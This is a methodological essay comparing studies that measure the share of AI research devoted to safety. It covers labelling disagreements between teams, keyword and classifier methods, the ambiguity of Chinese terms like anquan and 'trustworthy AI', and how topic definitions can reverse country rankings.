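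The two projects also counted many of the same papers. About 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three conferences the tracker covers. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, they have the same number of papers from those conferences.

Similar models can make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

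Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65, although oddities in the human ratings could explain some of that. These results suggest that Gemma is a somewhat better check on a DeepSeek model than another DeepSeek model would be, but not an independent one.

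Two models can agree more often without being more accurate if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each wrongly label 100 papers as safety research in a corpus with 9,800 papers on other subjects. If their errors were independent, only about one paper would be mislabeled by both. If the phrase "safe reinforcement learning" led both models to the same error, they might both mislabel 80.

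## How far different methods agree on the same papers

Two models given the same prompt can agree closely with each other and still give a very different count from a team with its own rules. Comparing studies by different teams is therefore a better test of how much the method matters. Silva and Oduro looked up papers that Roytburg and Miller had already classified and compared the labels.

### The same papers under two sets of rules

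Roytburg and Miller had selected 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies covered. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of them (79%) in their own corpus by matching title, conference and year. Many of the other 1,129 are probably workshop papers and demos, which only Roytburg and Miller collected.

The table compares the earlier labels with those from the first stage of Silva and Oduro's method. Explainability has its own row, although Roytburg and Miller count it as part of safety. The published results are percentages, so the numbers of papers are approximate.

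| Earlier label | Papers | Now ethics | Now safety | Now reliability | Now general machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 1,696 (81.1%) | 98 (4.7%) | 94 (4.5%) | 201 (9.6%) |
| Safety | 1,882 | 181 (9.6%) | 514 (27.3%) | 583 (31.0%) | 604 (32.1%) |
| Explainability | 344 | 63 (18.3%) | 66 (19.2%) | 153 (44.5%) | 62 (18.0%) |

The studies agree well on which papers are about ethics but poorly on which are about safety. If explainability counts as safety, only 580 of 2,226 safety papers (26%) kept that label. The second stage would probably have lowered that number further, since it dropped 31% of all safety candidates. It may have dropped a smaller share of these 580, because two teams had already judged them to be about safety.

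When both studies placed a paper in either safety or ethics, however, they usually chose the same field. They agreed on 2,276 of these 2,618 papers (87%, with a kappa of 0.68). Most of their disagreement was about whether a paper belonged to either field.

Agreement also varied between conferences, from 96.6% at FAccT and 95.3% at AIES, which both specialise in ethics, to 37.3% at NeurIPS. Silva and Oduro do not define agreement here, but it seems to be the share of the earlier study's papers that they classified as either safety or ethics.

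The high figures are easy to reach because Roytburg and Miller kept more than nine in ten of all the papers at FAccT and AIES. A method that accepted everything would have included every paper they kept.

NeurIPS is a harder test because most of its papers are about neither safety nor ethics. The 37.3% probably includes some ethics papers, which the two studies usually agreed on. If a fifth of the NeurIPS papers were about ethics and Silva and Oduro accepted those at their average rate of 86%, they would have accepted only about a quarter of the safety papers. Roytburg and Miller's keywords matched NeurIPS papers more than twice as often as papers from ICLR or ICML, so their language model may have had to judge more papers of doubtful relevance from NeurIPS.

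### Different definitions or mistakes

The disagreements over safety have more than one cause. Differing definitions explain why Silva and Oduro moved 736 of the 2,226 safety and explainability papers to reliability. Roytburg and Miller told their model that AI safety is about making advanced systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and listed robustness and interpretability among its topics. Silva and Oduro deliberately put most work on the robustness of narrow models in a separate class. A paper on whether an image classifier knows when it is likely to be wrong could therefore be safety under the first set of rules and reliability under the second, without either model making a mistake.

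Adding Silva and Oduro's reliability class to their safety class, to match the broader definition, raises agreement from 26% to 59%.

Another 244 papers moved to ethics, many of them probably also because the definitions differ. For example, Silva and Oduro count explanations for people affected by a decision as ethics, while the earlier study counts all explainability as safety. The earlier prompt also uses a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of a safety paper. Silva and Oduro's ethics class includes papers on how filtering out toxic language affects speakers of African American English, and a model following the earlier prompt could easily have classified some of those as safety.

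The remaining 666 papers moved to general machine learning, and these are the most likely to be errors. Silva and Oduro give the example of work on "conservative" reinforcement learning, which uses safety vocabulary in another sense. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. A conservative algorithm usually learns from recorded data and gives deliberately low estimates of the reward for actions that the data rarely cover. This stops the program from choosing an action just because it has overestimated the reward. Researchers often use the technique simply to get better results.

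But even this example may be partly a disagreement about definitions. "Conservative" is not among the keywords that Roytburg and Miller printed. A paper on the technique more likely matched "distributional shift" or "out-of-distribution", because a program that learns from old data often struggles with situations the data do not cover. Roytburg and Miller used "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a guide to the field, and robustness to distributional shift is one of its five problems. Under their definition, they could reasonably accept a paper on that problem.

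Roytburg and Miller's own checks also make it unlikely that the model made 666 plain errors. Two annotators agreed with more than 90% of a sample of its decisions, and Roytburg and Miller report that it misclassified only one of the papers they had labelled by hand to test the keywords. If the model had clearly broken the prompt's rules on 30% of the safety papers, the annotators should have noticed more of these errors.

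Some of the 666 are probably still mistakes. The prompt lists "scalability" as a safety topic, presumably meaning supervision methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable, but a language model could take it to include ordinary work on making algorithms handle more data. Silva and Oduro's model could also have wrongly rejected some papers, although they found none when they reviewed the cases where two models disagreed.

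Coders could separate errors from differences in definition by reading a random sample of the 666 papers and applying both sets of rules to each. A paper that failed both sets would be an error by the earlier study, and one that passed only the earlier study's rules would reflect a difference in definition. Any paper that passed Silva and Oduro's rules would be an error by their model.

### Safety papers outside the comparison

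Roytburg and Miller had selected all 4,317 papers in the comparison, so it gives no direct evidence about safety papers they missed. But the published totals allow a rough estimate.

1. Silva and Oduro's first stage labelled 3,172 papers as safety. Only 678 of these are in the comparison, which leaves 2,494.
2. Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. They also downloaded their data in October 2025, before that year's EMNLP, a large language processing conference. These three conferences account for 10,423 papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus. At the 2025 average, about 850 of them would have the safety label.
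3. That leaves about 1,640 safety papers from conferences that both studies covered.
4. Some of these may be among the 1,129 papers that Silva and Oduro could not match. Even if all 1,129 were, about 500 would remain.

The two studies found similar numbers of safety papers at the conferences both covered. Roytburg and Miller had 2,226 in the matched set, and Silva and Oduro had about 2,320. But only 580 papers are known to be on both lists. Each list contains about 4% of the papers at those conferences, and the two combined could contain as much as 6.7%.

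The most likely cause of this is the earlier study's keyword search. The definitions cannot explain it, because a broad definition should accept most of what a frontier definition accepts. The printed keyword list includes "AI alignment research" but not "alignment", and "jailbreaking" but not "jailbreak". A search for those exact terms would miss a paper about "aligning language models" or "jailbreak attacks" unless it also contained another keyword. The full list was apparently longer and may have missed fewer such papers.

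### Disagreement about what counts as AI

Reporting safety as a share of AI research also requires counting the AI papers. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four ways of doing this at CSET, using about 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards that each cited or were cited by at least one other.

The first method was a search for 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords. The second, "fields of study", compared each paper's text with text about each academic field from Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite. The third was a classifier trained on arXiv's subject tags, the same approach ETO uses. The last included every paper in any Map of Science cluster that was mostly about AI.

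The team also tested the methods on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences and on arXiv papers with known subject tags.

| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese affiliation | Recall, conference papers | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
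| Map of Science | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

The fields-of-study method and the classifier each selected about 2.7 million papers but had only 56% of them in common. Together, the four methods selected 5 million papers, and all four agreed on about 595,000 (12%). The methods are not fully independent, because CSET used an earlier version of the classifier to decide which clusters were about AI.

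The classifier did best in both tests, but it had an advantage because it had learned from arXiv's own tags and its training data included many of the conference papers. Some of the papers it missed were not about AI. One of the five examples Schoeberl and colleagues give is a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.

The choice of method also changed how far China appeared to lead the United States in number of papers. The share of papers with an American affiliation stayed at 13% or 14%, but the share with a Chinese affiliation ranged from 35% to 44%. China had 2.7 times as many papers as the United States by one method and 3.4 times as many by another.

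If a study found 40,000 safety papers, they would make up 1.5% of the AI papers found by the fields of study method but 2.3% of those found by the Map of Science. In practice the number of safety papers would also depend on the method, because ETO looks for them only among papers already classified as AI. The share stays the same if the AI classifier misses safety papers as often as other AI papers, but is too low if it misses them more often.

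### Comparing the published shares

The highest published shares come from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which counted 438 of 3,140 generative AI papers from universities and 255 of 1,272 from companies as research on "safety and reliability". The table compares these shares with the other estimates.

| Study | Corpus | Years | Definition | Method | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
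| Toner and Acharya | clusters mostly about AI | published 2022 | three technical areas | keywords, then checks by hand | 0.8% |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | broad | trained classifier | about 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, including workshops | 2020–2025, without some 2025 conferences | broad | keywords, then a language model | 2.8% (3.4% with mixed papers) |
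| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences, main tracks only | 2020–2025 | frontier | language model in two stages | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) |
| The tracker of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | frontier | language model | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | main machine learning and language processing conferences | 2025 | wide range of risks | keywords | about 12% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, universities | generative AI papers | January 2020–March 2025 | safety and reliability | sorting into eight categories | 13.9% |
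| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, companies | generative AI papers | January 2020–March 2025 | safety and reliability | sorting into eight categories | 20.0% |

Much of the variation comes from the years each study covers. Silva and Oduro's share for 2020 to 2023 alone is 0.9%, less than a third of their figure for the whole period. ETO's 2% is based on data that ends in 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences, so comparing it with 6.4% or 8.3% is misleading. For similar years, ETO's share is about twice Silva and Oduro's. That fits ETO's broader definition, although ETO also covers far more venues, and safety papers may be rarer in the additional ones.

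Toner and Acharya's figure is low because they counted only three areas. The 13.9% and 20.0% figures are high at least partly because their denominator excludes AI research that is not about generative models. They also include research on reliability, and nobody has measured how much each choice contributes.

Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12% may be higher than Silva and Oduro's 6.4% mostly because it includes ethics papers. Adding Silva and Oduro's 1,213 ethics papers for 2025 to their 1,282 safety papers gives 12.4%. The match could be a coincidence, because Chalkidis and Søgaard left "bias" out of their keywords. If they did count ethics papers, that would also help explain why their share rose by only a third between 2022 and 2025, since ethics grew much more slowly than safety.

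Growth rates vary just as widely. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 992 papers on "responsible AI", a broader category, at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29%. Over the same year, Roytburg and Miller's combined count of safety and ethics papers rose from 1,181 to 1,871, or 58%. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers rose from 160 to 580, or 263%. Including fields that were already large, such as fairness and privacy, lowers a category's growth rate.

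The similarity between Roytburg and Miller's share and Silva and Oduro's is harder to explain. Without the three 2025 conferences that the earlier study lacked, Silva and Oduro's share would be about 2.6%, only slightly below 2.8%. A definition that includes robustness and all explainability should have produced a much larger difference. Papers that the keywords missed probably made the earlier figure too low, while papers that Silva and Oduro would call general machine learning may have made it too high. Nobody has checked enough of either group to know how large these errors are.

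## Trustworthy AI and the vocabulary of Chinese research

Most of the counts compared so far depend on English titles and abstracts. They can still include much Chinese research, because Chinese researchers often publish in English and some Chinese journals also print abstracts in English. But two common Chinese terms do not match the categories counting studies use. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". "Trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能) covers robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability, which many counting studies divide between safety, ethics and security.

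### One word for safety and security

"AI safety" and "AI security" are both 人工智能安全 in Chinese. The phrase can refer to research on stopping AI systems from causing harm, on protecting them from attackers, or on using AI to keep something else safe, such as a computer network. An author writing in English has to choose between "safety" and "security", which gives a coder a hint about the subject that the Chinese phrase doesn't provide.

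Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that in international debates "AI safety" suggests extreme risks from advanced systems. The Chinese word *anquan* can also refer to the cybersecurity of AI models, or to "content security", which concerns politically sensitive material. He writes "safety/security" when the context does not show which English word fits.

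The meaning of *anquan* can change within a single paper. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Attributes and Practices of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Chinese-language review from Nanjing University, mention early on that extreme lighting can confuse a car's vision system and affect the *anquan* of self-driving. Nobody is attacking the car, so the English word would be "safety". Later they define 安全性 (*anquanxing*, the quality of being *anquan*) as an AI system's ability to resist manipulation and attack, and translate it as "security". But *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, an overview of AI ethics principles and governance technology in China, uses 安全性 to mean the safety of self-driving cars, and gives the example of a fatal accident in 2015 when a Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognise a road sweeper.

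English keyword searches also pick up papers that use AI to keep people safe. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) recall that when CSET looked at AI papers containing "safety" or "security", many had nothing to do with the safety of AI. Some were about detecting face masks or checking whether cyclists wore helmets. A Chinese search for 人工智能 and 安全 would pick up such papers too, and it could not separate safety from security.

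Most large studies use only English text, so a translator's choice of word can determine how they classify a Chinese paper. In their English abstract, Li and colleagues write that existing research focuses on "security and privacy", and they do not use the word "safety". Their translation is accurate because they define 安全性 in terms of attacks. But if a translator wrote "security" out of habit when translating a paper about accidents, an English search for "AI safety" would miss that paper.

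Even a whole document sometimes leaves the meaning unclear. In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Sheehan tried to infer from the surrounding text what kind of safety this meant. The call follows passages on food, drugs and biological hazards, which suggests large-scale threats to the public, but it also comes immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while a later article in the *People's Daily* used the phrase "frontier safety technology". Sheehan, a specialist, could not settle the question with the full text and two commentaries, so a coder who has only a title will often have to guess.

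### How "trustworthy AI" became an umbrella term in China

Chinese officials began with a different term, "responsible AI" (负责任的人工智能). A committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology published principles for developing it in 2019. *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* lists research that could put such principles into practice, including explainable AI, rigorous safety testing and federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Researchers were therefore already grouping these topics under governance.

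"Trustworthy AI" got its first high-profile Chinese white paper in July 2021. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, wrote it with a research lab at the e-commerce company JD. The preface of CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) names stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns. In the main framework, trustworthy AI has five characteristics, which MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) translates as follows:

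- reliable and controllable
- transparent and explainable
- data protection
- delineation of responsibility
- diversity and inclusiveness

The white paper's recommendations are just as varied. CAICT and JD Explore Academy propose wider use of federated learning and of differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. They also propose new laws, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. A count that treated every topic in the white paper as safety research would include privacy engineering and insurance as well as research on keeping very capable systems under control.

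Chinese documents do not always use "trustworthy" as an umbrella term. In September 2021 the ministry's governance committee issued ethical norms for AI, reprinted in 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024). One of their six basic requirements is to make AI "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), while fairness and privacy fall under separate requirements. According to Sheehan, the document also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, a central concern of frontier safety. "Trustworthy" is narrower here than in the white paper, and closer to what many people mean by AI safety.

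CAICT continued to use "trustworthy AI" in the broad sense. It had begun testing companies' products in a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme in April 2021, and trustworthiness and safety together are one of the main themes of its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (2022). In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a CAICT presentation, Wang (2023) includes on a single slide about problems of trust accidents involving self-driving cars, glasses that fooled the face recognition on 19 phones, deepfakes, leaks of personal data, and algorithms that nobody can explain.

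The term also entered Chinese technical standards. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* describes a group led by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with deputy leaders from companies such as SenseTime. The group's work includes a report on ethical risks, a specification for assessing deep learning algorithms and a white paper on trustworthy AI standards.

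These documents use "responsible" in 2019, "trustworthy" in 2021 and *anquan* in the Party's 2024 decision, so a search for any one of the three terms could miss relevant Chinese work. The differences don't show that one term replaced another, because different bodies wrote the documents for different purposes.

### The same umbrella in Europe and the United States

The Chinese white paper drew openly on foreign examples. CAICT and JD Explore Academy cite the G20's 2019 AI principles and describe trustworthy AI as an emerging global consensus. MacroPolo notes that their framework is close to the OECD's and almost identical to one from the consulting firm Deloitte.

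The European Union's expert group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, as quoted in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a data sheet from Portail Qualité in Luxembourg. International standards bodies also use the term, as in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its framework for managing AI risks.

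The table compares the Chinese white paper with the ISO/IEC report and with the keywords that Toney and Probasco took from the NIST framework.

| Property | Chinese white paper | ISO/IEC report | Keywords from NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | yes | yes | yes |
| Transparency or explainability | yes | yes | yes |
| Privacy or data protection | yes | yes | yes |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes |
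| Fairness or inclusiveness | yes | yes | yes |
| Controllability | yes | yes | no |
| Safety as a separate item | no | yes | yes |
| Security as a separate item | no | yes | yes |

The three lists are very similar. The main difference is that the Chinese white paper's five characteristics don't include separate headings for safety and security. In the other two lists, safety is one part of trustworthiness, so "trustworthy AI" covers more than AI safety and is not another name for it.

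Western institutions still use the term. RAi UK, which brings together Britain's academic research on responsible AI, published *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), from George Washington University, observes that policymakers worldwide have adopted "trustworthy AI" as a goal without agreeing on what it means.

Researchers have been slower than policymakers to adopt the label "trustworthy AI". CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* reports that trustworthy AI was not yet considered a research area in its own right, although explainable AI had become one.

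Some Chinese research groups use "trustworthy AI" as a heading for technical work. Tsinghua University's C3I laboratory lists papers under *Trustworthy AI* on its website, including one on why language models make up facts, one on the security of watermarks in AI-generated material, and one on defending against attacks on software that infers what a user wants. Bowen Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab and has called for more research on safety, co-wrote the first two. These examples show that relevant technical papers can appear under the label, but they are too few to show whether Chinese researchers use it more often than others.

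### Counting everything under the umbrella

Toney and Probasco tried to find trustworthy AI research in CSET's collection of scientific literature. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for any of 13 terms and their variants, such as "fairness", "privacy", "robustness", "reliable" and "safe". They found 322,209 papers, or 14% of all AI papers. That share is about seven times the 2% that ETO classifies as safety, though the two figures cover different years.

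Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco compared researchers' vocabulary with that of governments, using the same set of papers, in *Trust Issues* (2024). They read 10 policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States, and reviewed 650 of the papers by hand. They found broad agreement on what the terms mean but large differences in how often people use them. "Accountability", for example, was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents and the least used in research. A keyword list drawn from policy documents may therefore be a poor guide to the terms researchers use for their work.

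The study contains little about Chinese vocabulary. The team searched only in English, and China was not one of the five countries. The collection includes records from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large database of Chinese publications, but a Chinese paper could match only if its record had an English title or abstract containing one of the terms.

It is also unclear whether the keyword list included "privacy". Toney and Probasco include it among their 13 terms, but Toney-Wails and colleagues leave it out of their list, even though both searches found exactly 322,209 papers. Dropping such a common word should have lowered the total, so the later list probably omits it by mistake.

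A much bigger problem is that many of the terms are too general. Toney and Probasco counted how many of CSET's citation clusters contained an AI paper with each term. "Reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters and "safety" in 9,120, compared with 958 for "fairness" and 608 for "accountability". A word that appears in so many unrelated areas often just describes good performance, as when a paper calls a fault detector or a medical classifier reliable.

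To find more relevant research, they looked for clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers contained one of the terms. Only 18 clusters qualified, including six about adversarial attacks and others about explainable AI, federated learning and algorithmic fairness. They read the titles of the core papers in each cluster and judged all of them relevant to trustworthy AI, including those that didn't use any of the terms. The share of papers using the terms had risen in some clusters, from 25% to 57% for adversarial attacks and from 24% to 45% for federated learning. Some of that increase could be because researchers changed how they describe their work.

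### A Chinese review of trustworthy AI research

Li and colleagues instead reviewed other reviews. They wanted to know which qualities researchers associate with trustworthy AI and how to measure or improve them. Two master's students screened the papers independently and took disagreements to their supervisors.

They began by looking through a leading journal of computing surveys, where they found six relevant reviews. They used the vocabulary of those reviews, together with several standards and guidelines, to write a search that required three things:

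- a word for trustworthiness or one of its parts, such as "Privacy", "Secur\*", "Safe\*" or "Fair\*"
- a term for AI or machine learning
- a word for a literature review

The asterisks allow different endings, so "Secur\*" matches both "secure" and "security". The list needs both "Safe\*" and "Secur\*", while a Chinese search could use 安全 for both.

Li and colleagues ran the search on four databases, including Scopus, which they chose partly because it covers some Chinese-language publications. They did not search CNKI. The search returned 634 records. The text describes this as the total after removing duplicates, but it is the sum of the four databases' results, and the table labels it that way. All six original reviews were among the results, which they took as evidence that the search worked well. The test was too easy, because they had used those same reviews to choose the search terms.

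Screening left 30 reviews, and following citations and authors' other publications added four. Of the 34 reviews, 27 were in English and seven in Chinese. About a third had a first author at a Chinese institution. Local practice can affect a count. Li and colleagues excluded two reviews published in *IEEE Access* because the journal was on a Chinese Academy of Sciences list of journals to be wary of.

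They identified 21 qualities connected with trustworthiness. The table shows how many reviews discussed some of them.

| Quality | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 |
| Security | 13 |
| Explainability | 10 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Robustness | 3 |
| Reliability | 3 |
| Accountability | 3 |
| Human agency and oversight | 2 |

Privacy or security appears in 21 of the 34 reviews. Only two discuss human oversight, which Li and colleagues define as keeping AI systems under human control so that they do not endanger people. Of the topics on the list, human oversight is the closest to the frontier definition of safety. Because the sample consists of reviews, the figures show which topics reviews had covered by March 2022, not how many studies existed on each. They also combine Chinese and foreign research, so they do not show what Chinese researchers were working on.

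Li and colleagues organised the 21 qualities under the EU guidelines' four principles of human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Fifteen fitted these principles. The other six, including portability and ease of use, came from a general standard for software quality. A paper on making AI software portable could therefore count as trustworthy AI research under this scheme, though few people would call it a safety paper.

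### One paper under different methods

The review by Li and colleagues is a useful test case because it is a Chinese paper with "trustworthy AI" in its title and an abstract in both languages. The table shows how several of the methods described earlier would treat it if it were in their corpus.

| Method | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "AI safety" or "safe AI" | missed | neither phrase is in the title, abstract or keywords |
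| Search for 人工智能安全 | missed | the characters never appear together in the title or abstract |
| Search for 可信人工智能 | found | the phrase is in the title |
| Roytburg and Miller's printed keywords | missed | the abstract spells out "artificial intelligence" |
| ETO's definition | uncertain | it covers some topics that count and others that usually do not |
| Concordia AI's frontier rule | excluded | it does not study frontier models |

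Roytburg and Miller list "trustworthy AI" as an ethics keyword, along with "data privacy". The paper's English title uses "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" instead, and nothing else in the title or abstract matches either of their printed lists. If their search had recognised the longer form, the paper would have matched only an ethics keyword and counted as pure ethics.

The paper would also have had to pass screening by their language model, whose prompt excludes surveys without a new contribution and software engineering papers that are not specific to AI. The model could reasonably have accepted it, since Li and colleagues offer a new framework and write about AI systems throughout. But the model might have rejected it because the framework combines ethical principles with ordinary software qualities.

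Under ETO's definition, a coder would have to decide what the paper is mainly about. Measuring and improving the trustworthiness of AI systems sounds like safety research in ETO's broad sense, and so does defending them against attacks. But the abstract emphasises privacy as much as security, and ETO usually excludes research on protecting private data. The abstract also does not mention explainability, fairness or robustness, although the full paper discusses all three. I expect many coders would accept the paper, but they might reject it because ETO instructs them to reject unclear cases.

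Concordia AI's rule excludes the review, which covers research published before the end of March 2022 and deals with AI systems in general. The review also went online in January 2023, three months before the start of the period that Concordia's database covered.

A technical paper that Tsinghua C3I lists under trustworthy AI may count as safety research in one study but not in another. ETO would probably include the lab's paper on protecting intent detection from attacks, because it is about defending a model against malicious inputs. Concordia would include it only if the researchers had tested a frontier model. The lab's paper on watermarks might be more likely to meet Concordia's criteria, which include a category for watermarking, but it too would have to involve a frontier model.

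### Should trustworthy AI count as safety?

The best argument for counting trustworthy AI research as AI safety research is that much of the work is the same. MacroPolo describes most work on trustworthy AI as trying to make systems do what their designers intend, which is very close to ETO's idea of safety. If one team calls its defence against adversarial attacks "AI safety" and another calls the same defence "trustworthy AI", a study that counts only the first team's work leaves out the second's because of its wording.

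A study that ignores the label "trustworthy AI" could also miss work on human control. CAICT and JD Explore Academy include controllability in the first of their five characteristics and urge caution about artificial general intelligence. Even researchers who use a frontier definition should check papers on trustworthy AI before excluding them.

The argument against counting trustworthy AI research as safety research is that the label "trustworthy AI" covers too much. "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data", a well-known paper on federated learning, is among the most-cited papers in Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters. It matched the keywords "privacy" and "robust", though its title emphasises efficiency. A definition of safety research broad enough to include it would also include much of the work on training models with decentralized data.

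The concept is also disputed. Some philosophers argue that a machine is not the kind of thing people can trust. *Can Artificial Intelligence Serve as Trustee?* (He, 2023) defends the concept by looking at what makes an AI system worthy of trust, but accepts that earlier defences have failed. *The epistemologies of trust* traces the lack of an agreed definition to different worldviews, which more precise technical language would not reconcile. A definition of safety that includes "trustworthy AI" would be subject to the same disagreements.

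The case against counting every paper on trustworthy AI as safety research seems stronger, but that is no reason to leave the term out of a search. A study could search for 可信人工智能 (trustworthy AI), 负责任的人工智能 (responsible AI), 人工智能安全 (AI safety or security) and more specific terms, such as the Chinese for "adversarial attack", and then classify each paper by what its authors did. Coders who read Chinese would need to check whether *anquan* (安全) means safety or security in each case.

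Studies could also report privacy separately, since it is the largest topic in Li and colleagues' sample and one of the hardest to classify. They list seven of the 34 reviews as discussing privacy and none of the other 20 qualities. A researcher who counted all trustworthy AI research as safety research would include all 34 reviews, but leaving out those purely on privacy would reduce the count to 27, about a fifth fewer.

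## How privacy, fairness and security papers change country comparisons

When a study excludes privacy papers from every country's count, some countries lose more papers than others. Suppose countries A and B have each published 1,000 papers that count as AI safety under the widest definition, and each paper has one topic.

| Topic | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 400 | 150 |
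| Robustness | 150 | 350 |
| Fairness | 300 | 100 |
| Privacy and security | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A study that counts only alignment papers will find that country A leads country B by 400 to 150. Adding robustness papers narrows the lead to 550 to 500. Adding privacy and security papers puts country B ahead by 900 to 700. If the study then adds fairness papers, the countries tie.

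Eight definitions of safety include alignment and some, all or none of the other topics. A leads under five, B leads under one, and the countries tie under two. A's largest lead, 2.8 to 1, comes from counting only alignment and fairness.

ETO's definition falls somewhere in the middle because it covers the first three topics but excludes most privacy work. If half of each country's privacy and security papers met that definition, country A would lead by 925 to 800.

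Adding a topic reverses a ranking only if the country that is behind leads in the new topic by more papers than it trailed by before. B has 250 more papers than A on privacy and security, which outweighs A's 50-paper lead on alignment and robustness. Large topics are more likely to reverse a ranking than small ones, because a country could publish ten times as many papers as its rival on a small topic and still gain only a few dozen papers.

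### Stanford's counts by topic and by country

To find out whether real countries differ like this, we would need each country's paper count for each topic. The closest data are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. Stanford HAI used keywords to find 1,521 such papers from 2025 and sorted them into four topics. Some papers belong to more than one topic, so the topic counts add up to 1,756.

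| Topic | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 521 | 641 | +23% |
| Fairness and bias | 408 | 462 | +13% |
| Transparency and explainability | 355 | 405 | +14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 186 | 248 | +33% |

Stanford HAI also counts papers by country. In 2025, China had 812, the United States 394, Singapore 112 and the United Kingdom 103. But the report does not break down any country's papers by topic.

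The missing numbers can't be worked out from the totals. Of the 1,521 papers, 641 were about security and safety and 880 were not. China had 812 papers, so anywhere from none to all of the 641 could have had Chinese authors. Neither extreme is likely, but the totals don't show whether China or the United States published more papers on the subject. Even a full breakdown by country could not separate research on misaligned models from research on model theft, because security and safety share a category.

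Two other Stanford sources provide part of the missing data. The 2025 edition of the report splits each topic's papers by conference, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) counts each country's responsible AI papers at each of the same six conferences. Combining them to estimate how many papers each country published on a topic would require assuming that researchers from different countries work on the same mix of topics, which is what we are trying to test. If half of the responsible AI papers at a conference were about fairness, for example, we would have to assume that half of each country's papers there were too.

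Fattorini and colleagues also use these counts to score each country on responsible AI, and their formula may favour ethics research. For each conference, they rescale the counts so that the country with the fewest papers gets 0 and the country with the most gets 100. They then take a weighted average of the six results.

Suppose the leading country has 200 papers at NeurIPS and 40 at AIES, a conference on AI ethics, and the lowest country has none at either. One more NeurIPS paper would raise another country's NeurIPS score by half a point, while one more AIES paper would raise its AIES score by 2.5 points. Unless the weights compensate, an AIES paper counts five times as much, so a country that publishes on fairness at AIES could outscore one with just as many robustness papers at NeurIPS.

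The choice of conferences can instead lead a study to undercount privacy research. Stanford HAI warns that its privacy counts are probably too low, because some of this research appears at specialist conferences it does not cover, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. A country whose privacy researchers prefer those conferences would have more papers left out than one whose researchers publish at NeurIPS.

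### A sudden reversal in Stanford's figures

According to the 2026 edition, the United States had 788 responsible AI papers in 2024 and China had 322. China took the lead in 2025, with 812 papers to the United States' 394.

Shifts in topic popularity probably do not explain the reversal, because each topic's share of the topic labels changed by less than two percentage points. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. However, Fattorini and colleagues report that China already published the most AI papers in 2023, so that lead does not explain why the reversal was so sudden.

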